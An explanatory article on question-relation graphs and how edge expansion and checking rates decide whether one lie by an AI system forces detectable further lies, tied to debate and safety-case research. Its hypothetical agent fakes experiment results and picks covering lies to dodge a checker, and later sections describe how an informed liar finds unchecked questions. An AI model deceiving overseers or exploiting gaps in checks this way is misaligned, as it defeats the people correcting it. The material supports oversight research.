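# How connected must a set of questions be for one lie to show? Expansion, density and checking rates in question-relation graphs

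## What is a question-relation graph, and why should one lie need others?

A person who lies about one fact often has to lie about a related fact. Someone who invents a trip abroad may also have to invent a flight, and then a reason why the passport has no stamp. In a question-relation graph, the nodes are questions and the edges are the logical relations between their answers, so one can count how many relations a false answer breaks and how many more false answers it would take to satisfy those relations again. This matters for overseeing AI systems because researchers have methods that may limit how often a system answers wrongly, but they have much less control over which answers are wrong. If a lie on an important question always required many other lies, a limit on the number of wrong answers would rule out that lie too.

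In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, imagines a conversation in which one lie leads to others. Someone explains an absence by claiming to have been on a business trip. When asked about its purpose, the liar cites confidential negotiations with a major client. The questioner offers to call the liar's boss to thank them, and the liar says the boss is out of the office. Each answer invites the next question, because a trip has a purpose, confidential negotiations need the boss's consent, and the boss can be called. Yudkowsky argues that cause and effect connect facts in more ways than a liar can foresee.

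*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* claims less than its title suggests. Yudkowsky concedes that "Not all lies spin out of control", and one of his favourite examples turned out to be such a lie. He had imagined telling a geologist that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. His later essay *Dark Side Epistemology* reports a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would pass. A reader commenting on the original essay raised a more serious objection. The reader thought that an AI could lie about whether changes to its own goals had led it to accept the destruction of humanity, and that this lie would contradict nothing anyone could check until the AI began to act.

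Measurements of human lying fit the modest version of the claim. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) drew on 2,084 truthful and deceptive accounts of events. The deceptive accounts contained about five lies each on average, which made up roughly a third of the words. These counts do not separate lies that protect an earlier lie from lies told for other reasons.

### Eight questions about an experiment

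Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to run an experiment on Tuesday on a machine reserved only for that experiment. The agent never runs it and reports invented figures. A checker, either a person or another program, can ask the agent eight questions.

| Name | Question | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Did the agent run the experiment on Tuesday? | no |
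| Machine | Was the reserved machine busy on Tuesday? | no |
| Log | Does the machine's log hold a job for Tuesday? | no |
| Bill | Did the provider charge for machine time on Tuesday? | no |
| File | Did the experiment's program write a results file? | no |
| Figures | Did the reporting software copy the figures from a results file? | no |
| Data | Was the dataset on the machine by Monday night? | yes |
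| Doubt | Did the agent expect the experiment to fail? | yes |

A relation is a rule that excludes some combinations of answers to two or more questions. Six of the relations here are two-way, meaning that either answer fixes the other. Nobody else may use the machine, so the answer to Machine must match the answer to Run. The program writes a results file whenever it runs, and nothing else writes one, so File must match Run. The log records every job, which ties Log to Machine. The provider charges for busy hours and works out the charge from the log, which ties Bill to both Machine and Log. The reporting software copies the figures from the file whenever one exists, which ties Figures to File.

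The seventh relation is one-way. The experiment cannot run without its data, so a yes to Run requires a yes to Data, but a no to Run allows either answer to Data. A one-way relation is an implication, which the speaker breaks only by affirming the premise and denying the conclusion. The question Doubt has degree zero, meaning that it takes part in no relations. The agent can therefore lie about it without contradicting any other answer, much as the reader of Yudkowsky's essay feared for questions about an AI's goals.

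Now let the agent answer yes to Run and tell the truth everywhere else. A contradiction is a relation that the given answers break, and this lie produces two of them, one with Machine and one with File. The relation with Data holds, because the data really was there. A covering lie is a further false answer that makes an earlier lie contradict less. The lie set, written S, holds all the questions that the agent answers falsely, and it grows as the agent covers its tracks:

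| Question added to the lie set | Contradictions that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run–Machine, Run–File | 2 |
| Machine | Run–File, Machine–Log, Machine–Bill | 3 |
| File | Machine–Log, Machine–Bill, File–Figures | 3 |
| Figures | Machine–Log, Machine–Bill | 2 |
| Log | Machine–Bill, Log–Bill | 2 |
| Bill | none | 0 |

The first covering lie removes one contradiction and creates two, so the number of contradictions rises before it falls. With yes-or-no answers, a two-way relation breaks exactly when one of its questions is in the lie set and the other is outside it. The relations with exactly one end in the lie set make up its boundary, written ∂S, and each covering lie moves the boundary further out. A lie set that includes Run is free of contradictions only if it contains all six questions, because two-way relations connect them all.

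If all six answers are false, the agent's story about Tuesday is consistent, and comparing the answers won't expose it. The checker also needs an anchor, a question whose true answer it can establish independently. If the provider sends its invoice straight to the company, Bill is an anchor, and the checker would catch a false answer to it. The agent's best remaining plan is to lie about Run, File and Figures and tell the truth about the rest, which leaves one contradiction, between Run and Machine.

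Whether a single contradiction gives the agent away depends on how often honest systems contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on logical problems in several equivalent wordings. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored 86% for consistency on propositional logic and 50% on nested negations (sentences of the type "it is not the case that X is not Y"). A checker that flagged every contradiction would often accuse honest systems. It therefore needs a tolerance, a number of contradictions that it lets pass, and the agent's one contradiction may fall within it.

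*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, treats a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will accept it as true. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. Lies and honest errors break the same relations, and the pattern of false answers doesn't reliably show which is which, because a system with one coherent misconception will also give wrong answers that agree with each other.

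Researchers have already built such graphs from language models' answers, to address honest errors. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) started from a model that answered yes both to whether giraffes give live birth and to whether spiders do. They had the model produce reasons for each answer, asked it whether it believed those reasons, and repeated the process backwards to build a graph for each question, with more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints. A solver then removed contradictions by reversing the set of answers with the smallest total penalty, with a lower penalty for answers in which the model was less confident. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but they report only that accuracy did not suffer. This is to be expected, because reversing a true answer to fit a false one restores consistency just as well as correcting the false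 one, and a lie told to cover another lie does the same.

### Guarantees about the share of wrong answers

Forced lies matter because of scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. In May 2025, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a research agenda built on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data and training time, will produce a system that meets some specification. If theorists can remove the known obstacles, such proofs will usually promise a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated share of failures. Standard learning theory treats these failures as randomly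 scattered over the questions, but UK AISI wrote that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model "could strategically control the failures".

For example, if ε is 1%, a system that answers 10,000 questions can get 100 wrong. Suppose 20 of the questions are about whether the system has tampered with its own code. If its errors were random, an average of 0.2 would fall on those 20 questions. But a system that chose where to err could lie on all 20 and still be allowed 80 other wrong answers.

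Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where this gap sits in a full argument for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it with false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

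1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, with training still going on, the share of mistakes does not drift past a somewhat larger ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

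Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where errors will fall, so for the fourth claim they assume that each one does as much harm as it could. They then argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that the error rate allows fewer than that before the company resets the agent's environment. This argument works only in what they call low-stakes settings. Where a handful of wrong answers could do the damage, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails too because training during deployment can no longer correct the system in time. They do not think current techniques support a strong argument even in low-stakes settings.

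The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so its ε counts every incorrect answer. A bound on ε still limits lies, because a system cannot tell more lies than it gives incorrect answers. But the bound is harder to meet, because honest mistakes count toward it too. UK AISI would like theorists to treat honest mistakes and lies differently, and its list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, includes making precise the intuition that an accidental mistake is less harmful than an intentional one.

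### From the average to the single question

A bound on the share of wrong answers is an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee would cover every question, including the one on which a strategic system has the most incentive to lie. Forced lies may let us derive the second guarantee from the first. Suppose the bound allows at most εN false answers to N questions, and let m(q) be the size of the smallest lie set that includes question q and breaks no relation. If m(q) is greater than εN, lying consistently about q would take more false answers than the bound allows, so a system within the bound must either tell the truth about q or leave a contradiction for the checker to find.

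The inference is only counting, so the difficulty is in its premise. In the experiment example, m(Run) is 6. If the eight questions were the whole graph, the lie would need 75% of the answers to be false, and any realistic ε would exclude it. If the same eight were among 1,000 questions about the agent's work, with no further relations to Run and its neighbours, six false answers would be 0.6% of the total, and an ε of 1% would allow the whole false story. The number of false answers a lie needs must therefore grow in proportion to the graph. Whether it does depends largely on edge expansion, a measure of how many relations lead out of a group of questions compared with the group's size.

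*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debate protocol, contains the closest published example of a lie that forces a fixed share of others. A debater named Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so at least one sixth of her statements about individual papers are lies. An ε of 5% over those statements would rule the lie out. In the protocol, Alice's opponent instead picks a paper at random from those she counts in her favour and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie.

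The forced share depends on the margin. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one false statement is enough to turn the majority, and the forced share drops to about 1%. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. This gives them a guarantee for each individual question, whereas an earlier protocol for the same class of problems guaranteed honesty on all but a small fraction of questions. But it also restricts the arguments Alice may use, so the guarantee doesn't cover questions whose only arguments are too sensitive.

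A lie can also force others at every level of a large structure while the share of false answers stays far below ε. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *Handling adversarial errors*. A checker asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even, then asks the same about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and compares the three answers. It picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until the question concerns a single number, which it checks by hand. Suppose the AI wrongly holds that 1 is prime and answers everything else to match. Every range that begins at 1 then gets the wrong answer, which affects about fourteen questions in a tree of roughly 16,000, or less than 0.1%. All the comparisons are consistent, since a relation among three answers can hold when two of them are false and the third is true. The hand check reaches the number 1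 once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano was writing about the errors of a learning system, but a liar could answer in the same way.

It is also hard to say what ε is a share of. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI met this problem with a similar bound on human judges' errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). People may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that lie almost entirely within that fraction. A reader added that all the answers relevant to one question can be a tiny part of the whole. The same holds for lies. A checker can make m(q)/N large by restricting the graph to questions closely tied to the one that matters, but then the error bound has to hold on that small set, and a bound that training has established over questions in general does not guarantee this.

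## How do connectivity and expansion decide how far a lie must spread?

In the experiment example, the lie about Run needed five covering lies because two-way relations connected six questions. To find out whether that number grows with the graph, we start with the checker's best case, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer, every relation is two-way, and the checker holds all N answers and compares them across every relation. A checker that looks at only some relations will miss some contradictions, so the results below are upper limits on what comparing answers can achieve in such a graph.

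The theorems come from graph theory and were proved with communication networks, error-correcting codes or quantum physics in mind. Applying them to lies only requires showing that contradictions and boundary relations are the same thing.

### Why the contradictions are the boundary

With yes-or-no answers, a two-way relation can only require that two answers be the same or that they be opposite. A false answer is the true answer reversed, and the true answers satisfy every relation. If the speaker reverses one answer in a related pair, a match becomes a mismatch or a mismatch becomes a match, and the relation breaks. If the speaker reverses both, the relation still holds. A relation therefore breaks exactly when it belongs to the boundary of the lie set S, so the number of contradictions is |∂S|.

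If the checker tolerates no contradictions, no relation may have one false end and one true end. If Run is false, every question related to Run must be false too, then every question related to those, and so on. One lie therefore forces false answers throughout the connected component, meaning every question that a chain of relations can reach from Run. This holds whether the component has six questions or six million, and however many relations it has beyond those needed to connect it.

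The complete flip, in which every answer in the component is false, breaks no relations because none has just one end in the lie set. As in the experiment example, only an anchor can expose it.

Gnaciński, Rosicka and colleagues (2015), in *Linear game non-contextuality and Bell inequalities*, study the same structure as a game in which a referee asks questions and rewards answers that match or differ as the rules require. They use an older theorem that a graph of "same" and "opposite" relations has a consistent set of answers exactly when every closed loop contains an even number of "opposite" relations. If all the checker's relations are correct, every loop passes this test because the true answers are consistent. But if the checker has recorded one relation in a loop the wrong way round, that loop contains an odd number of "opposite" relations, and even an honest speaker's answers will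 produce a contradiction.

Lying is harder when questions have more than two possible answers. Rosicka and Severini (2016), in *Permutation graphs and unique games*, treat a two-way relation as a rule that pairs each answer to one question with exactly one answer to another. In a connected graph, one answer still fixes all the rest, so there are at most as many consistent stories as there are answers to a single question. Loops can reduce that number. They prove that with three possible answers, a connected graph has three consistent stories, one or none. If the relations are correct, the truth is a consistent story, so there must be either three or one.

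For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each worked the morning, afternoon or night shift. Ana worked the same shift as Ben, and Ben worked the same shift as Carla. Under the rota, if either Ana or Carla works the morning, the other works the night, and if either works the afternoon, so does the other. These facts are consistent only if all three worked the afternoon. If someone lies that Ana worked the morning, they must also say that Ben and Carla did, but the rota would then put Ana on the night shift. The lie therefore leads to a contradiction even if they change the answers for all three people.

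In such graphs, the boundary count is still a lower bound on the number of broken relations. A true answer at one end of a relation permits only the true answer at the other end, so every boundary relation still breaks, and relations between two false answers may also break. Among graphs of two-way relations, lying is therefore easiest when the questions are yes-or-no.

### How many lies a tolerance leaves room for

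If the checker tolerates no contradictions, the graph only has to be connected for one lie to force false answers to every other question. In a chain of 1,000 questions, each related to the next, a liar needs 999 covering lies, as many as in a connected graph of 1,000 questions with 100,000 relations. But honest answers contain contradictions too, so a real checker has to tolerate some number b of them. If it tolerates even one, a liar can pass the chain by answering every question on one side of a link falsely and every question on the other side truthfully, since only the two answers at that link contradict each other.

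Edge expansion, h, measures how well a graph holds up against this. It is the smallest value of |∂S|/|S| over all sets of at most half the questions, so a lie set of up to N/2 questions produces at least h|S| contradictions. If more than half the answers are false, the true answers form the smaller side. They have the same boundary, so there are at least h(N − |S|) contradictions. The checker accepts the answers only if |∂S| ≤ b, which gives

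min(|S|, N − |S|) ≤ b/h.

A speaker who passes has therefore told at most b/h lies or at most b/h truths. An anchor can rule out the complete flip. If b/h is small enough, an upper bound below one half on the error rate, like those discussed earlier, also rules out nearly complete flips. The speaker has then told at most b/h lies.

The six connected questions in the experiment example have an expansion of 1/3, because only one relation links Run, File and Figures to the other three. With a tolerance of one contradiction, the formula allows at most three lies, and the agent's best plan in that example was to lie about exactly those three questions, Run, File and Figures.

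The same counting shows when a covering lie reduces the number of contradictions. Suppose a question has d relations, and j of them lead to questions already answered falsely. Adding it to the lie set removes j contradictions and creates d − j new ones, so the total falls only if j is more than half of d. Manurangsi (2026) uses this move in a proof in *On Expansion of Random Regular Graphs*. If a graph's expansion is below 2, no question in the set with the lowest ratio of boundary to size can have more than half its relations crossing the boundary, because moving that question out of the set would lower the ratio further.

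In the experiment example, the number of contradictions rose from two to three and then fell to zero. A liar in a large random graph of degree 10 does much worse. The questions around a lie usually have only one relation to it, so the first covering lie removes one contradiction and adds nine. One lie produces 10 contradictions, two related lies produce 18, and three in a chain usually produce 26. *Expander Graphs and Their Applications* (Hoory, Linial and Wigderson, 2006), the standard survey of the subject, proves that in almost every large random graph of degree d, sufficiently small sets have at least about d − 2 boundary relations per question, however they are chosen.

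### Estimating expansion from an eigenvalue

Computing h directly means finding the worst of all possible lie sets, and 1,000 questions have about 10^300 sets containing at most half of them. Hoory and colleagues note that computing h exactly is co-NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large graphs. They also give a way around this problem that uses a number a computer can find quickly.

Suppose that every question has the same degree d and carries a number, and that we replace each number with the sum of the numbers on the related questions. If all the numbers start equal, each becomes d times as large. Certain other patterns of numbers are also multiplied by a constant factor. These factors are the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each related pair of questions and a 0 for every other pair. The largest eigenvalue is d. The second largest, λ₂, is the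 largest factor among the patterns whose numbers add up to zero.

Such a pattern has positive numbers in one part of the graph and negative numbers in another. It holds up well if most relations stay within a part, because then each number receives mostly numbers of its own sign. A λ₂ close to d is thus a warning that the graph has a weak seam somewhere. The theorem makes this precise:

(d − λ₂)/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2d(d − λ₂)).

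The proof of the left-hand side is short, and one line of it is more useful to a checker than the theorem. For any lie set S, write N − |S| on each false answer and −|S| on each true one, so that the numbers add up to zero. No pattern of this kind can do better than λ₂ on a standard measure of how well patterns hold up (the Rayleigh quotient). Working out the measure for this pattern gives λ₂ ≥ d − N|∂S|/(|S|(N − |S|)), or, rearranged,

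|∂S| ≥ (d − λ₂) · |S| · (N − |S|)/N.

The last factor is 1/2 when half the answers are false, which gives the theorem. When only a small fraction of the answers are false, the factor is close to 1, so the guaranteed number of contradictions per lie is almost twice as high.

The right-hand side helps the liar. If λ₂ is close to d, some lie set has few relations linking it to the other questions for its size. The proof shows how to find such a set by listing the questions in order of their numbers in the λ₂ pattern and cutting the list at the best place. A liar who knows the graph can do this calculation as easily as a checker can.

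The two bounds can be far apart. For a ring of 1,000 questions, they place h between 0.00002 and 0.013, and the true value is 0.004. But neither bound can be much improved in general. In a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 questions of degree 10, λ₂ is 8 and h is exactly 1, which equals the theorem's lower bound.

### Four graphs with about 1,000 questions

In a ring, each question is related to the one before it and the one after it. A liar who answers a block of neighbouring questions falsely produces two contradictions, one at each end of the block, whether the block has five questions, 500 or 900. A checker that tolerates two contradictions therefore can't limit how many questions the liar answers falsely.

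The second graph is a 32 × 32 grid with its edges wrapped round, so each of its 1,024 questions has four neighbours. A 10 × 10 block of lies has ten boundary relations on each side and so produces 40 contradictions. *Isoperimetry in product graphs* (Diskin and Samotij, 2024) restates a theorem of Bollobás and Leader which implies that no other set of 100 questions produces fewer. The number of contradictions grows with the block's perimeter while the number of lies grows with its area, so larger blocks produce fewer contradictions per lie. Beyond 256 lies, a band running round the grid produces fewer contradictions than a block, and the total is 64 however wide the band is. Lies on half the grid can therefore produce as few as 64 contradictions, so h is 64/512, or 1/8.

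The third graph has two clusters of 500 questions. Every question is related to every other question in its cluster, and only five relations connect the two clusters. One lie produces at least 499 contradictions, and 250 lies in the same cluster produce at least 62,500. Lying on all 500 questions in a cluster produces only five, because the only relations contradicted are those between the clusters.

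The fourth graph has 1,000 questions, each related to ten others chosen at random. Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024) prove in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs* that in large random graphs of degree d, λ₂ is very close to 2√(d − 1), which is 6 when d is 10. According to *Lecture Notes on Edge Universality for Random Regular Graphs* (2026), about 83% of such graphs have a λ₂ below that value. Expansion is therefore at least about (10 − 6)/2 = 2, so 100 lies create at least about 200 contradictions.

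That figure is cautious, and the formula that accounts for the size of the lie set raises it to 360. In *Lower bounds for the isoperimetric numbers of random regular graphs*, Kolesnik and Wormald (2013) count sets instead of using eigenvalues. They calculate how many sets of a given size and boundary a random graph contains on average. Where that average tends to zero, such sets almost certainly don't exist. For degree 10, this gives at least 4.9 boundary relations per question for sets of up to a tenth of the graph, and at least 2.43 for sets of up to half. By the first of these bounds, 100 lies produce at least about 490 contradictions.

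| Graph | Questions | Relations | Expansion h | Fewest contradictions with 100 lies | Fewest contradictions with half the answers false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrapped grid | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.125 | 40 | 64 |
| Two clusters | 1,000 | 249,505 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 5 |
| Random, degree 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | at least about 2.4 | at least about 490 | at least about 1,200 |

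The two clusters have about fifty times as many relations as the random graph but less than a hundredth of its expansion. Their density, or number of relations, means that a lie about part of a cluster contradicts many relations. Density doesn't help expose a lie about a whole cluster, because nearly all the relations are within the clusters, where the false answers agree with each other.

A false story with 500 lies in 1,000 answers would violate any reasonable bound on the error rate, but it needs that many only because the clusters are so large. Suppose the 1,000 questions instead form 100 clusters of ten, with every question related to the other nine in its cluster, and the clusters form a ring with one relation between neighbours. This graph has 4,600 relations, almost as many as the random graph. A false story that covers one whole cluster needs ten lies, 1% of the answers, and produces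 two contradictions. In the random graph, ten lies produce at least about 63.

The grid's weakness also worsens as the graph grows. A wrapped grid of 1,000 × 1,000 questions has two million relations, and half its answers can be false with only 2,000 contradictions, or 0.1% of the relations. A checker that tolerates 1% therefore couldn't limit the number of lies. In a random graph of degree 10 with a million questions, the same tolerance still limits the lies to 2.5% of the answers, because b and N grow together while h stays at about 2. The grid's low degree only partly explains its weakness. Manurangsi proves that large random graphs of degree 4, the same degree as the grid, almost always have an expansion of at least 0.489. At that expansion, making half the answers false in a graph of 1,024 questions would produce at least 250 contradictions, compared with as few as 64 in a grid of the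 same size.

More relations help expose a lie when they spread out across the questions. If a liar picks 100 of 1,000 questions at random in a random graph of degree 10, about 900 relations will break, though a clever choice might break only about 490. At degree 100, a random choice breaks about 9,000, and even the best choice breaks at least about 7,850, by Kolesnik and Wormald's bound for large graphs. The liar's choice of questions therefore matters less as the degree of a random graph rises.

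### The last lie

Suppose the checker tolerates contradictions in 1% of the random graph's 5,000 relations, so b is 50. With h at 2, the formula allows up to 25 lies. For sets of up to 1% of a large graph, Kolesnik and Wormald find at least 6.3 boundary relations per question, which lowers the limit to seven lies. Their method gives the same limit for 1,000 questions, since a random graph of that size contains on average only about 0.001 sets of eight questions with 50 or fewer boundary relations. Six lies are certainly possible, because a chain of six related lies produces at most 50 contradictions.

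Better expansion cannot bring the number down to zero. If the only false answer is to a question with ten relations, it produces ten contradictions, however well connected the rest of the graph is, so an isolated lie passes whenever b is at least d.

A tolerance below the degree, however, excludes the last lie if h is at least 1. In a set of s questions, each question has at most s − 1 relations to the others, so at least d − s + 1 of its relations lead out of the set. Diskin and Samotij also use this fact. For s from 1 to d, the set therefore has at least s(d − s + 1) boundary relations, which is never less than d. Sets of more than d questions, up to half the graph, have at least hs boundary relations, which is more than d. The same argument applies to the true answers when they are the smaller side. With a tolerance of nine, the speaker in the random graph can therefore only tell the truth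 throughout or lie about everything.

We can use these numbers to tell when a bound on the average error rate also gives a guarantee about each question. The earlier argument compared m(q), the size of the smallest consistent lie set that includes question q, with the number of false answers that the error bound permits. With a tolerance of b broken relations, the same comparison works if m(q) is the size of the smallest lie set that includes q and breaks at most b relations.

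For the random graph with an error bound of 1%, or ten false answers, the results are as follows:

| Tolerance b | Smallest lie set that includes q and passes | Guarantee about q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | all 1,000 questions | the answer is true |
| 10 to 49 | q alone | none |
| 50 | q alone, or q with up to about six others | none |

In the first row, the guarantee would hold even if the error bound were 99%. A ring also gives this guarantee, but only when at most one contradiction is tolerated. Expansion still rules out every lie short of the complete flip when up to nine contradictions are tolerated.

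In the last row, the check lowers the number of possible lies from ten to about seven. If the error bound were 5%, the check would lower the number from 50 to seven. This improves the average, but the liar still chooses which seven lies to tell, and those may be enough if only a handful of questions matter.

Adding relations until d exceeds b fails if the tolerance is a fixed percentage of all relations. A graph of N questions with degree d has dN/2 relations. Each question takes part in d of them, which is a share of 2/N whatever the degree. To exclude an isolated lie, the checker must therefore tolerate less than 0.2% of the relations when there are 1,000 questions and less than 0.0002% when there are a million.

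A checker can avoid this by setting a tolerance for each question. Suppose it rejects any set of answers that breaks more than half of one question's relations. An isolated lie breaks all ten of its relations, so it fails. To pass, each lie in the random graph needs at least five relations to other lies, so the lie set can have at most five boundary relations per lie. But Kolesnik and Wormald's lower bound for sets of up to 5% of a large graph is 5.49 per question. A lie set that passes must therefore contain more than 50 of the 1,000 questions, and an error bound of 5% rules that out.

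This gives a guarantee about every question while allowing many scattered contradictions. The guarantee depends on expansion, since in the graph of 100 small clusters a ten-lie story passes the new test as easily as the old one. The checker will also flag honest systems for every isolated error, because one honest mistake breaks the same ten relations as one lie.

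## How many relations must be checked to catch one lie?

So far the checker has compared the answers across every relation. Each comparison takes work, since someone may have to fetch a log or decide whether two claims really exclude each other, so a real checker will usually make only some of them. Suppose that the speaker gives committed answers, meaning answers fixed before the checker chooses what to compare, and that the checker then picks relations at random. If the graph has m relations and the lie set S breaks |∂S| of them, then k independent checks find at least one contradiction with probability

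1 − (1 − |∂S|/m)^k.

In the random graph with 1,000 questions and 5,000 relations, an isolated lie breaks ten relations, or 0.2% of the total. A hundred checks catch it 18% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 1,500 checks, or about 1,300 if the checker never repeats a relation.

Adding relations doesn't help, because an isolated lie breaks the same share of them, 2/N, at any degree. At degree 100 the lie breaks 100 of 50,000 relations, and a 95% chance of catching it still takes 1,500 checks. The number of checks grows in proportion to N, so a million questions require about 1.5 million checks.

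Large sets of lies are much easier to catch. A hundred lies in the random graph break at least about 490 relations, nearly 10% of the total, and 30 random checks find a broken one 95% of the time. If a tenth of the answers are false in a random graph of a million questions, 30 checks are still enough. Probabilistically checkable proofs rely on this by encoding a proof so that a few random checks suffice. Ordinary questions have no such encoding, and a single false answer may break very few relations.

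Contradictions among honest answers make isolated lies even harder to find. If honest answers break 1% of the relations, one lie raises the share to 1.2%. Distinguishing 1.2% from 1%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, would take nearly 30,000 random checks, but the graph has only 5,000 relations.

### Checking around an important question

If one question matters more than the others, a checker can start with that question's relations. If the speaker lied about it but told the truth about its neighbours, all ten of its relations break, and checking any one of them catches the lie.

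The liar can respond by lying about all ten neighbours too. These 11 lies satisfy every relation of the important question, but each neighbour has nine other relations, so the lies create about 90 contradictions there. A hundred random checks across the whole graph then find a contradiction 84% of the time, compared with 18% for the isolated lie. The local checks find nothing in this case, but they force the liar to tell more lies, which random checks are more likely to find.

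Covering one more step makes the liar easier to catch. In a very large graph, it would take 101 lies and produce 810 contradictions. In a graph of 1,000 questions, some of the neighbours' neighbours coincide, so it takes about 97 lies and produces about 700 contradictions, and 20 random checks catch the liar 95% of the time.

The checker doesn't need to check all ten local relations. Suppose it checks one at random and makes 100 random checks elsewhere. A liar who covers t of the ten neighbours passes the local check with probability t/10 and leaves 10 + 8t contradictions in the whole graph. The liar does best by covering six neighbours, and the checker then catches the lie 81% of the time. With two local checks, the liar does best by covering all ten, and the catch rate goes back up to 84%.

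The same retreat has very different effects in other graphs from the previous section. Each percentage is the chance that 100 random checks find a contradiction.

| Graph | Lie alone | Lie and all its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 contradictions, 18% | 3 lies, 2 contradictions, 18% |
| Wrapped grid | 4 contradictions, 18% | 5 lies, 12 contradictions, 44% |
| 100 clusters of ten | 9 contradictions, 18% | 10 lies, 2 contradictions, 4% |
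| Random, degree 10 | 10 contradictions, 18% | 11 lies, about 90 contradictions, 84% |

On the ring, telling more lies to cover the first adds no contradictions, however many the liar tells. In the small clusters it helps the liar, because the covering lies fill a whole cluster, leaving no true answers there to contradict them. Local checks lead the liar to tell more lies, and the graph's expansion determines whether the larger set of lies is easier to find.

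Local checks are more effective when the number of false answers is limited. If the speaker can give at most ten false answers out of 1,000, a liar in the random graph can make only nine of the ten neighbouring answers consistent with the lie. Checking all ten local relations is therefore certain to reveal a contradiction. In the small clusters, ten false answers are enough to avoid any contradiction.

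With a bound on the share of false answers, the checker can also pick another question at random and check every relation on a shortest path to it from the important question. If the important answer is false and the other answer is true, the answers must change from false to true somewhere along the path, and the relation at that point breaks. When at most 1% of answers are false, the randomly chosen answer is true at least 99% of the time, so the checker catches the lie at least that often, whatever other lies the liar has told to cover it. In the random graph, nearly every path takes four checks or fewer, and with a million questions a path would take about seven. The average path takes 16 checks on the wrapped grid and 250 on the ring.

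This works so well because every relation here is two-way, so a checker with one trustworthy answer could work out all the others without asking. Real relations are less exact, and errors build up along a path, so expansion helps by keeping paths short. If honest answers break each relation independently 1% of the time, an honest speaker will break at least one relation on a path of four about 4% of the time, and on a path of 250 about 92% of the time.

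### When the liar knows the checker's list

A checker may choose a list of relations in advance and use it every time, perhaps because it has automated those comparisons. Let p be the checking rate, the probability that any given relation is on the list. A liar who hasn't seen the list and lies about one question with d relations is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. For p = 0.3 and d = 10, this probability is 97%, and the checker makes about 1,500 checks.

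A liar who has seen the list can look for questions with no listed relations. *Band Random Graphs* (2026) gives the expected number of such isolated points in a random graph of this kind as N(1 − p)^d, in the notation used here. In the example, this is about 28 of the 1,000 questions. If the liar needs to lie about one particular question, there is a 2.8% chance that it is unchecked. But if a lie about any one of 100 questions would be enough, the chance that at least one of them is unchecked is about 94%.

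The liar can also falsify a whole group of questions if no listed relation connects the group to the rest, so the checker needs to know what connected parts the listed relations form. Percolation theory studies such parts in graphs where each edge is kept with probability p. Alon, Benjamini and Stacey (2004), in *Percolation on finite graphs and isoperimetric inequalities*, prove that in d-regular expanders with no short loops, a connected part containing a fixed share of the graph appears once p passes 1/(d − 1). They note that random d-regular graphs have the same threshold, which is about 0.11 when d = 10. *Percolation through Isoperimetry* (2023) places the threshold near 1/d for d-regular graphs with growing d and enough expansion.

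Below the threshold, a liar needs few further lies to cover the first. At p = 0.05 the list has about 250 relations, and an informed liar needs on average only one covering lie to satisfy all of them. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (Markbreit, 2026), notes from a lecture course by Michael Krivelevich, shows how suddenly this changes when any two points may be joined. The largest connected part grows only with the logarithm of N just below the threshold, but just above it contains a fixed share of all the points, while every other part is still of logarithmic size.

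At p = 0.3, well above the threshold, about 965 of the 1,000 questions belong to one connected part. A lie about any of them breaks a listed relation unless the speaker falsifies all 965, which any reasonable error bound rules out. That leaves about 35 questions where a lie could go undetected, 28 of them isolated and the rest in groups of two or three. Alon and colleagues also prove that expanders of bounded degree almost never have two large parts at any checking rate, so the liar is unlikely to find a separate third of the graph to falsify. Without expansion the threshold can fail, as in their counterexample, which joins several expanders in a ring by single edges. A list that omits a few of those edges splits the graph into large pieces.

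Ensuring that a lie cannot go unnoticed anywhere takes a much higher checking rate. In *Minimum degree k and k-connectedness usually arrive together*, Diskin and Geisler (2024) consider a list that grows by one random relation at a time. They prove that, in regular expanders whose degree grows with the size of the graph, the list almost always connects all the questions at the moment the last isolated question gets its first relation. *Hitting time of connectedness in the random hypercube process* (2024) gives a short proof of the same result for high-dimensional cubes. In the ten-dimensional cube from the previous section, the expected number of isolated questions at p = 1/2 is exactly one.

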